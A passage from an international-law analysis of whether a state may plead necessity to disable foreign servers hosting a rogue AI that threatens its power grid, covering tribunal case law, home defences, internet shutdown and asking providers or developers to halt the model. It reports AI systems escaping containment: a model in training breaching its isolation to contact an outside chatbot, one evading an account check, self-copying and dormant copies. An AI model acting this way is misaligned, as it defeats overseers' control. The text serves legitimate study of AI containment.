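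This analysis is more demanding than the one in *Sempra* because the tribunal used Egypt's own conduct as evidence rather than a hypothetical policy. It found that Egypt had been protecting other customers at the company's expense, but it did not calculate whether an equal distribution would have prevented the blackouts.

B could look for the same kind of inconsistency. If copies of the AI system were also attacking A's grid from servers in A or in a powerful ally's territory, and A disabled only the ones in B, A would find it hard to maintain that disabling servers was the only way to stop the blackout. The same would be true if A kept its own factories' remote connections to the grid open because closing them would have hurt business.

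The timing also counted against Egypt. The interruptions at Damietta had begun in 2006, five years before the revolution, and the gas supply had still not resumed after the unrest ended. The tribunal concluded that the real cause was a long-standing shortage, which Egypt had brought on by subsidising consumption and doing too little to encourage new production. A state that starts an emergency measure before the emergency, or continues it afterwards, appears to have had another reason for it. If A had already been trying to get into the provider's servers for intelligence purposes, B would certainly cite that against it.

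The tribunal also held that Egypt had to prove every element of the plea, partly because the relevant facts are known almost exclusively to the state that relies on necessity. Likewise, B has no way of knowing whether A's substations can run without a network connection, so A would have to produce the evidence.

### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

Governments have sometimes acted as though the requirement could be met. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British territorial waters, spilling oil towards the coast. After attempts to deal with the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. According to the International Law Commission's Commentary, Britain claimed that it had decided to do this only after all other means had failed. It offered no legal justification, and no state protested.

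Unlike Hungary, Britain had first tried less drastic options, which had visibly failed. The peril was also already under way, and bombing the ship would clearly help.

But the incident cannot prove much about the law. No court reviewed Britain's claim that nothing else would work, and other governments may have kept quiet because they sympathised or had nothing at stake. Britain did not plead necessity as an excuse, so it may not have thought it needed one. The target was a wreck on the high seas, whereas A would be interfering with working machines on B's territory, and B would be far more likely to protest.

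States later concluded a convention on intervening against oil pollution on the high seas, so that a coastal state in Britain's position could rely on a treaty. State A has no comparable treaty for servers.

The Commission also gives the older example of the Russian fur seals dispute of 1893. Russia feared that hunters would exterminate the seals and banned hunting in an area of the high seas shortly before the season opened. It told Britain that the ban was provisional and that it was willing to negotiate a longer-term agreement. A might similarly act before its deadline and tell B that the shutdown is temporary. This would make it harder to accuse A of using the emergency as a pretext, though it would not prove that A had no alternative.

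### How judges have used alternatives

In most of these decisions, the judges asked whether the state could have protected itself while respecting the other side's rights, whether or not that was cheaper. The alternative would often have cost the state more. As early as 1912, an arbitral tribunal rejected the Ottoman Empire's excuse for paying a debt to Russian claimants late. It said that paying the 6 million francs, or borrowing the money, would not have endangered the empire. In later cases, Hungary could have paid for water treatment, and Egypt could have asked its own industries to use less gas.

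Several of the alternatives, most clearly the Danube negotiations, depended on cooperation. The *CMS* tribunal likewise noted that other countries in economic crises had renegotiated or postponed their obligations while preserving their essence. For A, the equivalent would be to ask the provider or B's government for help, even though neither has caused the problem.

A state pleading necessity has to prove that it had no alternative, while judges may reject the plea after naming an alternative that merely looks plausible, and sometimes without naming any. This follows partly from the burden of proof, since a state that leaves the matter in doubt has not proved its case, but it goes further than that burden requires. A tribunal can require the state to explain why an alternative would have failed without assuming that every proposed alternative would have worked.

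These short passages may deserve limited weight. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* and *CMS*, the judges also found that the peril was not serious or certain enough and that the state had contributed to its own difficulties, so they would have rejected the plea even if there had been no other way. Judges have less reason to examine alternatives carefully when the answer will not change the result. A could reasonably ask a court to be more thorough if the rest of its case was sound.

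### Why a cyber emergency is different

Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, whose 2022 article Lahmann discusses, think the only-way requirement works badly in large economic crises, because a government then needs a combination of measures and none of them will be the "only way" when a tribunal looks at it in isolation. They also criticise judges for using hindsight, and argue that only alternatives that existed when the peril arose should count.

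Lahmann agrees with much of this but doubts that the first criticism applies to most cyber incidents. These incidents usually have a single source that technicians can identify, at least in principle, and the options for stopping them are limited. A's engineers can test whether blocking the AI system's traffic cuts it off from the grid, and may know within minutes, whereas Argentina could not rerun its crisis with a different currency policy.

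This helps A in one respect, because a court could not dismiss its plea by saying that there are always many approaches to a crisis. With 36 hours left, there may be only four or five, and A can address each one. The gravel and water treatment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* are a better model than the policy debates in *CMS*, because they were practical measures that the judges could compare with the harm Hungary wanted to prevent.

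The requirement is also harder to avoid when an alternative can be tested quickly. Where economists disagree, a government can say that it made a defensible choice. A can't say that if it never tried to block the traffic and a test would have taken ten minutes. The slow pace of the earlier crises is therefore a poor reason to relax the requirement for A, though it is a better reason to ignore alternatives that need months or years, such as a new treaty or a redesigned grid. Lahmann likewise argues that neglected software updates are no longer an alternative once the peril is imminent.

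AI systems could weaken the distinction between the two kinds of crisis. Lahmann assumes one identifiable source, which fits an AI system confined to 300 servers in B. If the system had copied itself to machines in a dozen countries, A would probably need to disconnect some equipment, ask several providers for help and disable servers remotely, all at once. No single step would prevent the blackout. A court that followed *CMS* could then find an alternative to each step taken separately, while a court that followed *LG&E* would ask whether A needed all the steps together and whether the operation in B had to be one of them. The second approach is fairer to A, but it comes from the only one of the three Argentine awards in which the state's plea succeeded.

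## Alternatives that might fail or would also break the law

Some of A's alternatives would probably fail, and others would break international law, as the remote operation does. The International Law Commission said little about either problem. The fullest discussion is in ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), in which a three-member committee annulled the award in *Enron v. Argentina*.

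In January 2002, Argentina let the peso fall and converted dollar contracts into pesos. The *Enron* tribunal rejected its plea of necessity after preferring the evidence of one economist, Sebastián Edwards, to that of another, Nouriel Roubini. Edwards thought Argentina could have let the peso fall without converting the dollar contracts, and helped the borrowers who could no longer pay. The annulment committee objected that the tribunal had treated an economist's opinion as the answer to a legal question, though it did not dispute his economics.

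According to the committee, the tribunal first had to work out what counts as another "way", including whether a measure counts if it would also break international law or is much less likely to work. The committee also asked who should judge the alternatives and with what knowledge, which matters most when A has to defend its decision afterwards.

The committee left these questions open because its job was to review the award, not to decide the case again. Wilson (2012), in *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision*, welcomes the decision as a step away from reading "only way" literally. But the committee accepted that a tribunal could still find the literal reading correct. A can therefore cite the decision to show that the law is unsettled, but not to support its own answer.

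### Alternatives that also break the law

On the literal reading, A can plead necessity only if there were "genuinely no other measures" it could have taken. The committee agreed with Argentina that governments can almost always respond to an economic crisis in more than one way, so on this reading the plea would rarely if ever succeed in such a crisis.

The literal reading also gives an odd result when all the options are unlawful. Suppose A could save its grid either by disabling the 300 servers or by disabling the equipment in B that connects them to the internet. Both operations would infringe B's sovereignty. Since A could do either, neither is literally the only way, and A would lose its plea because it had two unlawful options instead of one. The Commentary avoids this result by counting only "otherwise lawful" means as alternatives.

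The committee suggested another reading, under which A would lose its plea of necessity if it could have used a lawful measure or committed a less serious breach. A state whose options were all unlawful could still plead necessity if it chose the least serious breach. A could then act against the servers or the network equipment, whichever was the less serious breach.

Singh (2010), in *The Enron Annulment Decision's exposure of Necessity's Endemic Uncertainty*, objects to the view that an unlawful but less serious alternative can defeat the plea of necessity. He argues that international law has no scale for ranking breaches by gravity, apart from breaches of peremptory norms. He also points out that under existing authority only lawful alternatives defeat the plea. Letting less serious breaches count too would make a defence that is already very hard to establish even harder.

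The second objection correctly describes the "otherwise lawful" rule, but the Commission also said that the plea does not cover conduct beyond what is strictly necessary, so A cannot choose freely among unlawful options. Manton combines the two points by reading "only way" as "only lawful way", with an exception where the state could have breached the same obligation to a lesser extent. Without that exception, he argues, a state with several unlawful options could pick the worst of them.

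Singh's first objection is harder to answer when the options breach different obligations. Suppose a treaty requires A to keep its data links with B open. A could stop the AI system's commands by cutting every link, which would breach the treaty but leave everything in B untouched. It could instead comply with the treaty and break into the servers. Cutting the links might disrupt thousands of unrelated businesses. Breaking into the servers would affect far fewer people, but B may regard an intrusion on its territory as worse in principle. Manton's exception would not settle the matter, because it covers only choices between breaches of the same obligation.

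Even so, international law sometimes grades breaches by seriousness. Under Article 51 of the Commission's articles, countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account "the gravity of the internationally wrongful act". Manton cites that article in reply to Robert Sloane, who doubts that international law has any agreed hierarchy for weighing one state's interests against another's. Manton grants that such comparisons can be difficult, but notes that the law of self-defence and of countermeasures requires equally difficult comparisons, and few people think states should give up those doctrines.

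A could avoid much of the difficulty by comparing effects, as Arimatsu and Schmitt do when they ask which operation would harm other states least. Cutting off 40 servers for an hour is clearly a smaller intrusion than wiping all 300, even without a complete ranking of legal rules. When choosing between the servers and the data links, A should at least record how many people each option would affect, and for how long. If the numbers are close, A probably has a real choice. If one option would be far more disruptive, B or its businesses will want to know why A chose it.

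### Lawful alternatives that might fail

The ICSID committee imagined a state with two possible measures. One would break international law but is 90% likely to be 90% effective. The other is lawful but only 50% likely to be 60% effective. The committee asked whether the state would lose its plea if it chose the unlawful one.

If a measure that fails achieves nothing, the committee's unlawful measure averts 81% of the harm on average (0.9 × 0.9), and its lawful one averts 30% (0.5 × 0.6). Suppose the blackout would cut off ten million people in A. Disabling the servers would keep the power on for an average of 8.1 million of them if it matches the unlawful measure. Running some of the substations by hand would keep it on for an average of 3 million if it matches the lawful one.

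Two options with the same average can differ in a way that probably matters in law. A software patch that has a 30% chance of saving the whole grid and otherwise does nothing would protect 3 million people on average, the same as running the substations by hand. B could at least say that the patch was a way of safeguarding the grid, though not a reliable one. It would be harder to say that about running the substations by hand, which would leave four million people without power even if everything went well. A should therefore estimate separately how likely an option is to work and how much it would save if it did.

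Singh thinks effectiveness has to count. He accepts that, on a formal reading, any lawful measure, however weak, defeats the plea of necessity. But he argues that the plea exists so that a state can deal effectively with a threat to an essential interest, and that it would serve little purpose if the state had to choose a measure that would probably fail. The Commentary is at least consistent with this. It rules out higher cost and inconvenience as reasons for rejecting a lawful option, but it does not mention a lower chance of success.

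However, Singh also refers to measures that would "best protect" the state, which could make the requirement far too weak. Suppose a telephone call to the provider had a 90% chance of stopping the AI system and A's own operation had a 95% chance. If A could always choose the more effective measure, it could skip the call and break into the servers. A state with a skilled cyber force could nearly always claim that its own operation was better. That would be hard to reconcile with Arimatsu and Schmitt's view that superior technology does not entitle a state to act when the host state is willing and able to stop the threat.

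Manton instead proposes a minimum threshold. The plea fails if an alternative would safeguard the interest, even if the unlawful measure would work better. The state can disregard any alternative below the threshold. On this approach, A would presumably have to make the telephone call, because a 90% chance is good enough. It could probably disregard the committee's lawful measure, which has a 50% chance of working and would leave much of the harm in place even if it worked.

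Manton illustrates the point with dollarisation, one of the policies the *CMS* tribunal treated as alternatives for Argentina. Argentina's troubles arguably came in part from tying an overvalued peso to the dollar, so adopting the dollar outright might not have helped. Manton thinks the tribunal should have examined this.

Manton does not say how likely a lawful alternative must be to work before it rules out A's operation. A threshold much lower than the one for the operation itself would be hard to defend. Arimatsu and Schmitt thought "some prospect" of success too little to meet that one. If they are right, a slight chance that some lawful measure would work should not be enough to rule out an intrusion on B.

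B could cite the Danube dams case, in which partial measures counted against Hungary, but A could reply that its own peril, unlike Hungary's, is imminent.

### Judging lawful means together

A may also go wrong by assessing its lawful options one at a time. Suppose its engineers think there is a 50% chance that the provider will shut down the servers in time and a 60% chance that a filter on A's own network will block the system's commands. Either would save the grid if it worked. A's remote operation has a 75% chance of success, so each lawful option looks worse on its own.

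But A can try both. The provider has a 50% chance of failing, and the filter has a 40% chance. If the two are independent, there is a 20% chance that both fail (0.5 × 0.4) and an 80% chance that at least one works. Together, A's lawful options are better than the operation, and B could fairly say that A rejected them only because it considered them separately.

The calculation assumes that the options are independent. Suppose the 60% option is a request to B's government, which would pass it on to the provider, instead of a filter. If the provider has nobody on duty who can shut down the servers, both options fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the combined chance of success is only 60%, the same as for the stronger option alone. A's lawyers should therefore check whether several options rely on the same people, network connection or password before treating a long list of options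 as safe.

A could also argue that it needs the operation in addition to the lawful measures. If the operation's success doesn't depend on whether the provider or the filter succeeds, adding it would cut the risk of a blackout from 20% to 5%, and disabling the servers would be the only way to achieve that reduction. Whether Article 25 allows this depends on whether an 80% chance of saving the grid already safeguards it. A may have to accept a 20% risk of a short power cut, but it is much harder to call the grid safeguarded when there is a 20% risk of a blackout that would shut down hospitals for a week.

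Often A can avoid the question by using the lawful measures first and checking whether the system's commands still reach the substations. A then knows whether the measures worked and does not have to rely on an 80% estimate. The estimate matters only if trying the measures first would use up the time A needs for the operation.

All these figures are illustrations, not a legal formula. Manton found no earlier practice on how to compare the effectiveness of different measures. He doubts that lawyers could weigh probabilities so precisely, since even the economists in the Argentine cases did not present their evidence that way. A's engineers would rarely know whether an option had a 50% or a 60% chance of working, but they could tell a court which options they thought would probably work, which ones depended on each other, and why.

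### When the AI system runs in several countries

In the example so far, disabling the servers in B would probably prevent the blackout. Now suppose copies of the AI system are running in five countries, including B. Whether disabling the copy in B is the "only way" to safeguard anything depends on how the copies work together.

If each copy controls a fifth of the substations, disabling the one in B would keep the power on for about two million people. That should be enough for A to argue that the operation safeguards an essential interest. The text of Article 25 does not require a measure to avert the whole peril, and even the stronger measure in the committee's example was only 90% effective. B could still ask whether the loss of that fifth of the grid would be grave enough by itself.

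A has a much weaker case if any one copy can black out the whole country. Disabling the copy in B would then achieve nothing unless A also stopped the other four. Even if each operation independently had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. With copies in twelve countries, the figure falls to 28%, so the overall plan would probably fail even if A were confident in each operation.

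Disabling one copy might also give A time to respond. Suppose the copy in B holds the stolen passwords for the grid, and the other copies would need six hours to obtain new ones. A could use those hours to get crews to the substations, and the operation would then help to safeguard the grid. Without crews to send, A would only postpone the blackout.

### Judging a package of measures

Economic crises have raised the same problem, so Paddeu and Waibel criticise tribunals for assessing emergency measures one at a time. In *Necessity 20 Years On* (2022), they call the only-way requirement "wholly unrealistic" for large crises such as pandemics and financial collapses. They argue that tribunals should judge the whole package of measures, writing in a passage Lahmann quotes that "to assess a single measure of this package alone is artificial".

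Lahmann replies that cyber incidents usually have a single source. That might hold even for an AI system with copies in five countries if all of them depended on instructions from B, but not if each copy can act without the others. Suppose the other four governments agree to shut down the copies on their territory, but B's government cannot be reached and the provider does not answer. Disabling the servers in B looks useless when considered alone, because the other four copies could still cause the blackout, but it is the last step needed to save the grid once those copies are shut down. A court could not sensibly assess the operation without taking the other shutdowns into account, so on this point Paddeu and Waibel's argument fits the AI case better than Lahmann's.

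But A should not be able to justify an operation just by making it part of a larger plan. Manton criticises the *LG&E* tribunal for accepting that Argentina needed an economic recovery package without examining what was in it. He objects that a state could then succeed even if its plan did little about the crisis or went far beyond what the crisis required. A might likewise include servers it wanted to disable for intelligence reasons and call the whole plan necessary.

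A court could guard against this by first asking whether A needed the package, and then considering the package without each unlawful step in turn. If the rest would still have protected the grid, perhaps with a lawful measure in place of the missing step, the plea should not cover that step. This may be feasible for an AI system, because engineers can often see from network logs which sites are sending commands to the substations.

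Under this approach, A could not treat the five host states as a group. It owes each of them a separate obligation, so it would have to explain why it needed to act on each one's territory. Suppose A could save the grid by disabling any three of the five copies. B could say that A should have chosen three of the others, but so could every other host state. If none of the five will consent, every choice is unlawful, and A's plea should not fail just because it could have made a different unlawful choice. A would still have to choose the three operations that would do the least harm. But if three of the other governments are willing to shut down the copies on their own territory in time, A has a lawful way to save its grid and no case for entering the servers in B.

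## Protecting systems at home and filtering traffic first

State A should look first at what it can do on its own territory. A does not need anyone's consent to unplug its own substations or refuse traffic from a foreign server, and neither step normally infringes any right of B. A also controls the equipment and the staff, so it would struggle to argue that these measures were unavailable.

Lahmann concludes from this that if purely defensive measures, such as disconnecting part of a network, patching software or installing backups, are enough to repel the threat, a state must use them before it interferes with anything abroad, even if they are more expensive or less convenient. How much this rule requires of A depends on whether these measures can stop an AI system.

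### Measures inside the grid

The most direct measure is for the grid operator to disconnect its operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as circuit breakers. The operator cuts all the OT's outside connections, including those to the internet, to its own office network and to equipment makers that do remote repairs. The AI system can then send no more commands to the OT, whichever servers it runs on.

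Some governments already want utilities to prepare for this. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched the CI Fortify programme. According to SecurityWeek, it urges operators to prepare to isolate their control systems without shutting down completely, and to keep delivering essential services for weeks or even months. Australia and its partners have published similar advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the developments that make attackers more capable.

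Isolation can fail if the operator overlooks a connection or if the isolated equipment depends on a system outside it. For example, a substation that takes its clock signal from the office network may malfunction as soon as it is disconnected. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* therefore advises water utilities to map every connection in advance and remove any dependence on office systems that would make isolation fail.

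Disconnection may also come too late. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA as telling operators to assume that attackers "will have some access to the OT network" already. If the AI system has left a program in the substations that will open the breakers at a set time, the operator has to remove it, usually by reloading the equipment from clean backups. *Cyber Responsibility to Protect* (Gross, 2015) recommends offline backups and parallel networks. The AI system cannot alter an offline copy, but if the operator made that copy after the break-in, the copy may also contain the program.

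Patching fixes the flaw the system used to get in, and changing the passwords makes stolen ones useless. Neither removes a program that is already inside, and a capable AI system may find another flaw.

Crews can also switch off remote control and work the breakers by hand. CISA wants operators to practise this in case isolation fails, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. The AI system cannot get round manual operation by changing its address, but manual operation is limited by how many trained people A has and how far they must drive.

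### Measures against the traffic

A can also leave the grid connected and try to stop the AI system's commands before they reach it. The simplest method is to block the internet addresses of the 300 servers at the operator's firewall.

State A could filter more widely by ordering the companies that carry traffic across its border to discard anything going to or from the provider's addresses. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), by which each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. These announcements rely on trust between networks, as Vermeer (2025) explains in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND. A careless announcement in State A could therefore spread abroad and cut the provider off from customers in other countries. State A would then no longer be acting only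 at home, and it might need a defence for the filter as well.

If copies of the AI system use a domain name to find each other or to fetch instructions, internet companies in A can redirect that name to a computer that A's authorities control. The instructions then don't arrive, and the authorities can see which machines in A tried to fetch them. However, A can redirect only the lookups that companies in A handle. Taking over the name itself may require help from a registry abroad.

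The times below are rough estimates for an operator with staff on duty.

| Measure | Time before it works | Main cost to A |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the controls | Minutes at one site, hours for a whole grid | No remote control or outside technical support |
| Patching and changing passwords | Hours, or days if nobody has written a patch | An untested patch may stop the equipment |
| Restoring backups | Hours to days | Equipment out of service, recent settings lost |
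| Running equipment by hand | Hours | Overtime, slower repairs, lost efficiency |
| Blocking addresses | Minutes | Lost contact with others who share the addresses |
| Filtering at the border | Minutes to hours | The provider's customers in A lose their service |
| Redirecting domain names | Minutes to about a day, because computers store old answers | Little, unless legitimate services use the same name |

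Blocking, filtering and redirection rely on an address or name that the AI system can change. It could relay its commands through a newly rented machine in another country or a hijacked computer inside A. The grid operator can make this harder by setting the controls to accept commands only from a short list of known machines, since the AI system would then have to take over one of them.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls firewalls and malware detection essential but says they may be insufficient to contain an AI system outside human control. State A could cite this warning to explain why it did not rely on a firewall. The warning is less useful for explaining why A did not try disconnection, which doesn't require A to recognise the AI system's traffic.

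A must also avoid contradicting itself. If it says a filter would fail because the AI system can move to other machines, B will answer that disabling 300 servers would fail for the same reason. A can meet this objection if rerouting the traffic is much easier than moving the system. A cheap rented computer can relay commands, whereas a large AI model needs powerful hardware to run. The system might therefore change its address in minutes but take days to find suitable new servers. In that case, blocking its traffic would not work for long, but disabling the servers might.

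### How many defences A has to try

Lahmann's earlier article, *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* (2020), required a state to exhaust "all purely defensive, non-intrusive ways" of averting the peril. Taken literally, that standard would make A install patches it knew were useless. Lahmann's 2023 version of the duty requires defensive measures only as long as they are sufficient, which fits Article 25 better.

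Lahmann said in 2020 that whether a state could realistically exhaust its defences was mainly a technical question. He approved of a five-stage model from Germany's interior ministry that allowed hacking back only after purely defensive measures had proved insufficient. He now argues that states should have such an emergency plan ready, with a clear risk assessment for each measure. If A openly followed its plan, he would give A the benefit of the doubt, even if later analysis showed that a less intrusive defence would also have worked.

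That would help A a good deal, but it is Lahmann's proposal and appears in neither Article 25 nor the Commentary. It also conflicts with Manton's view that a tribunal may use evidence that emerged later. Any benefit to A should depend on the quality of the plan, because A could otherwise write a plan that goes straight from a firewall to hacking and then claim credit for following it.

The only-way requirement seems to give a less prepared state the better plea of necessity. If A's grid operator has practised isolation, it can cut its links and keep the power on, so A has a lawful alternative and cannot plead necessity. If the operator has never practised, cutting the links may cause the outage that A fears, so A may not have that alternative.

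Gross thinks states exposed to cyber incidents should have duties to prepare for them, but accepts that many of these duties are not yet law. He adds that many states may lack the means to monitor continuously. A's neglect would therefore matter mainly under the separate condition that A must not have contributed to the emergency.

### Cutting off the grid or the whole country

Under Lahmann's rule, A must cut its grid controls off from the world before it touches servers in B, provided the grid can run that way. The expense and inconvenience of losing remote control don't excuse A from this step. A would also find it hard to call a few days of isolation intolerable when CISA is telling American utilities to plan for months of it. But CI Fortify doesn't prove that A's grid could run in isolation. CISA is urging operators to begin developing that ability, which suggests that many don't have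 it yet.

Cutting off the whole country is a harder case, which arises only if isolating the grid is not enough. Suppose the AI system has also taken over a million internet-connected heat pumps and home batteries in A, and could overload the grid by making them all draw power at once. The grid operator cannot take them offline, because they use their owners' home internet connections. If filters fail, A could stop the commands from B by closing every data link with other countries.

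Vermeer's paper is the closest study of such a step, although it concerns a more extreme scenario. He asked whether the United States could shut down the internet worldwide to stop a rogue AI that had spread across the globe and threatened catastrophe. He considered three methods:

- The large companies that form the internet's backbone could withdraw their BGP announcements, which would make nearly all of it unreachable. The United States would need control of almost all these companies at once, and most are probably based elsewhere.
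- The 12 organisations that run the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be more practical. But stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use numerical addresses instead.
- Governments could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as private lines and satellites. Vermeer expects this to slow traffic without stopping it.

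Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet.

A could not treat a global shutdown as a lawful alternative anyway, because it would disable networks in nearly every other country. A can lawfully cut its own networks off from foreign traffic instead, which is also easier. Vermeer notes that the United States might be able to isolate itself by making its own backbone companies withdraw their route announcements. A smaller country might have only a few companies and cables to deal with. Isolation would probably work if the AI system ran only in B, but not if a copy was already inside A or could reach A by satellite.

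Vermeer's pessimism also gives A no reason to skip isolating its grid. He deliberately left out local measures such as dividing up networks, and thought the omitted options were probably critical to an overall strategy.

B could therefore argue that A had a lawful option with a good chance of working. A would have to reply that the option was too harmful to count as an alternative.

### When an alternative costs too much

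The Commentary does not limit the burden that a state must accept. Manton suggests a limit, which is that an option is not feasible if its burden would itself endanger an essential interest. The 1912 award on the Ottoman debt gives this limit some support, since it implies that the tribunal might have excused the empire if paying would have ruined it.

When the alternative would also harm the grid, A can compare the two harms directly. Suppose the blackout would leave ten million people without power for days, while isolating the controls would mean two-hour power cuts for 500,000 of them. The isolated grid would work badly, but A would still have safeguarded it. If isolation would instead leave six million people without power for as long as the blackout would, A would be protecting fewer than half of the ten million, and B could hardly call that safeguarding the grid. The law sets no numerical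 threshold between these cases.

Blocking all data at the border would harm different interests. Vermeer says that industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions depend on the internet, and he expects massive economic harm if a country shuts it down without preparation. In the statement reproduced by CCDCOE, the Dutch government counts the water supply and the banking system as essential interests, along with the electricity grid. It adds that a state may be justified in invoking necessity when "virtually the entire internet is rendered inaccessible".

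If losing the internet is serious enough to excuse a breach of international law, A can hardly be required to inflict that loss on itself to avoid a breach. This is an inference, because the Dutch government was describing the harm that a state may act against and did not discuss alternatives. A nationwide cut might leave some domestic services running, but a long one would probably still be more than A has to accept.

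The Dutch statement also suggests a way to decide which defensive measures A must try first. In the government's view, damage that is merely "an impediment or inconvenience" cannot support a plea of necessity. A could apply the same threshold to the harm these measures would cause it. If that harm would be too slight to justify a plea, A has to bear it. If it would be grave enough to justify one, the measure is not a real alternative. No court has adopted this test, but it would stop A from calling a harm grave when the AI system causes it, and B from calling the same harm an inconvenience when A's own defensive measure causes it.

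The result of this test depends largely on how long the measure lasts. Cutting the country off for ten minutes while the heat pumps install an update is an inconvenience, but doing so for a week could stop wage payments and deliveries of medicine.

A would also have to show that nothing milder would have worked. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses to a hostile AI system into three classes. The mildest includes monitoring and targeted isolation, the next includes shutting down networks, and the most severe includes shutting down power and production. B could use a scale like this against A. A should have considered blocking only the provider, or only the type of connection the heat pumps use, before it rejected a nationwide cut as intolerable.

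Gruetzemacher also warns that people who relax containment before removing the threat will face the same threat again. Suppose A can tolerate isolation for three days and the AI system is still running on the fourth. Isolation alone has not saved the grid, but it has given the provider and B's government three more days to switch off the servers. B could fairly say that isolation and a request for help would have been enough together.

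### What A must do at home in the running example

In the running example, A would begin with the measures that take minutes. It would block the 300 addresses, change the passwords and set the controls to accept commands only from approved machines. If the commands returned an hour later because the AI system had taken over an approved computer at a maintenance company, A would know that filtering was not enough.

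The grid operator then starts to disconnect the controls. Of its 200 substations, 170 can run without an outside connection, and crews can reach another 20 before the 36 hours are up. The last ten, which supply 400,000 people, need remote control because nobody is available to run them by hand. State A can protect the other 190 at home, so it cannot plead necessity for them, however much the crews cost.

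A has a better argument about the other ten, but B can say that A must put up with a power cut for 400,000 people until the crews arrive next morning. Whether A must do so depends partly on whom those substations serve. CISA recommends that operators identify their critical customers in advance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. If A had first sent its crews to the substations that supply hospitals, the remaining harm might not be grave enough for the plea, but if it had left those substations until last, B would ask why it had not protected them sooner.

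The engineers also need to know what the AI system has left inside the grid. If a program there will open the breakers by itself, A needs its backups, and disabling the servers in B would achieve nothing. If the program is waiting for a command, cutting the connection in A would stop it just as well as disabling the servers. So the operation in B helps only where A cannot safely cut the connection at its own end, as with the ten substations or the million heat pumps. Even there, A cannot yet say that the operation is the only way, because the provider may be able to switch off the servers.

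## Asking the cloud provider or the AI developer to shut the system down

Isolating the grid may leave A with a few exposed substations and a day or so to protect them. The provider can switch off the 300 servers because it owns them, and the developer may be able to switch off the AI model the servers depend on. Neither company would have to break into anything, so if either can act in time, A has a lawful alternative.

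### What the provider can do

From outside, A's officers see 300 internet addresses, but the provider can see which account rents the servers, how the customer pays and who else uses the same equipment. Cloud customers often share a physical machine, so a state that breaks in may disrupt an unrelated business. *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* gives the example of attackers who hide behind a hospital's server. Destroying the server could also stop functions that patients depend on.

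The provider can also stop the servers in stages from its own management system. It can first disconnect them from the network but leave them running, which stops the commands to A's grid and preserves the servers' memory for investigators. It can then copy the disks, suspend the account so that the AI system cannot rent replacements, and look for other accounts with the same payment details, because, as Gruetzemacher warns, an AI system may have left dormant copies on other devices before anyone contained it. A could cut the connections by hacking in, but that would alter the machines and might destroy evidence that A needs for its plea.

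The provider may not know who its customer is. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but an AI system might get round such checks. During a test in 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model failed to find the money for a number, then got round the requirement by finding a free email service that did not ask for one. However, a provider can suspend an account without knowing who opened it.

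A more practical problem arises if the provider rented the 300 servers to a reseller, because the provider's records may then show only the reseller's name. The provider can still disconnect the 300 addresses that A has listed, but the reseller may be the only one who can tell whether the same user has rented other servers.

### What the developer can do

Whether the developer can shut the system down depends on where the model runs. If the servers in B hold only a program that sends requests to a model on the developer's own computers and carries out the replies, the developer can revoke the program's access, and the servers will get no further instructions from the model. But if the model itself is on the 300 servers, the developer cannot switch it off. Someone could have stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or the developer could have published them. The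 developer could then only give A advice, for example about how the model tends to behave when it loses a connection.

A's engineers can often tell which case applies. A large model needs powerful graphics processors, so if the 300 servers are ordinary machines, the model is probably running somewhere else. A would then have a weak justification for disabling the servers, because the model could keep operating from other rented machines. Revoking its access would be lawful and would probably work better.

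The company running the model may be neither its developer nor the cloud provider in B. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls services that host and run AI models "inference providers" and asks governments to require them to secure the systems they control. If an inference provider is running a published model for the program in B, A should ask it to stop.

Developers already cut off dangerous users of the models they run. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyber operations, scams and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities when it thought that was appropriate.

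A developer can also stop its own models quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains that the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests.

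B could cite OpenAI's 35-second shutdown system to show that a developer can stop a model almost at once, but that figure applies only to the company's research jobs. OpenAI says it runs its public services separately and can already take them offline, but it doesn't say how quickly. The 35 seconds also begin only once somebody has decided to act. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A should expect most of the delay to come from convincing the people who can order a shutdown.

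### Requests, orders and machines abroad

A can start by telling the provider what the servers are doing and asking it to enforce its terms of service, which will normally forbid attacks on other people's networks. This request does not compel anyone or interfere with anything in B, so it breaches no obligation to B or C. The provider may worry that its customer will sue, but that does not make the request unlawful under international law.

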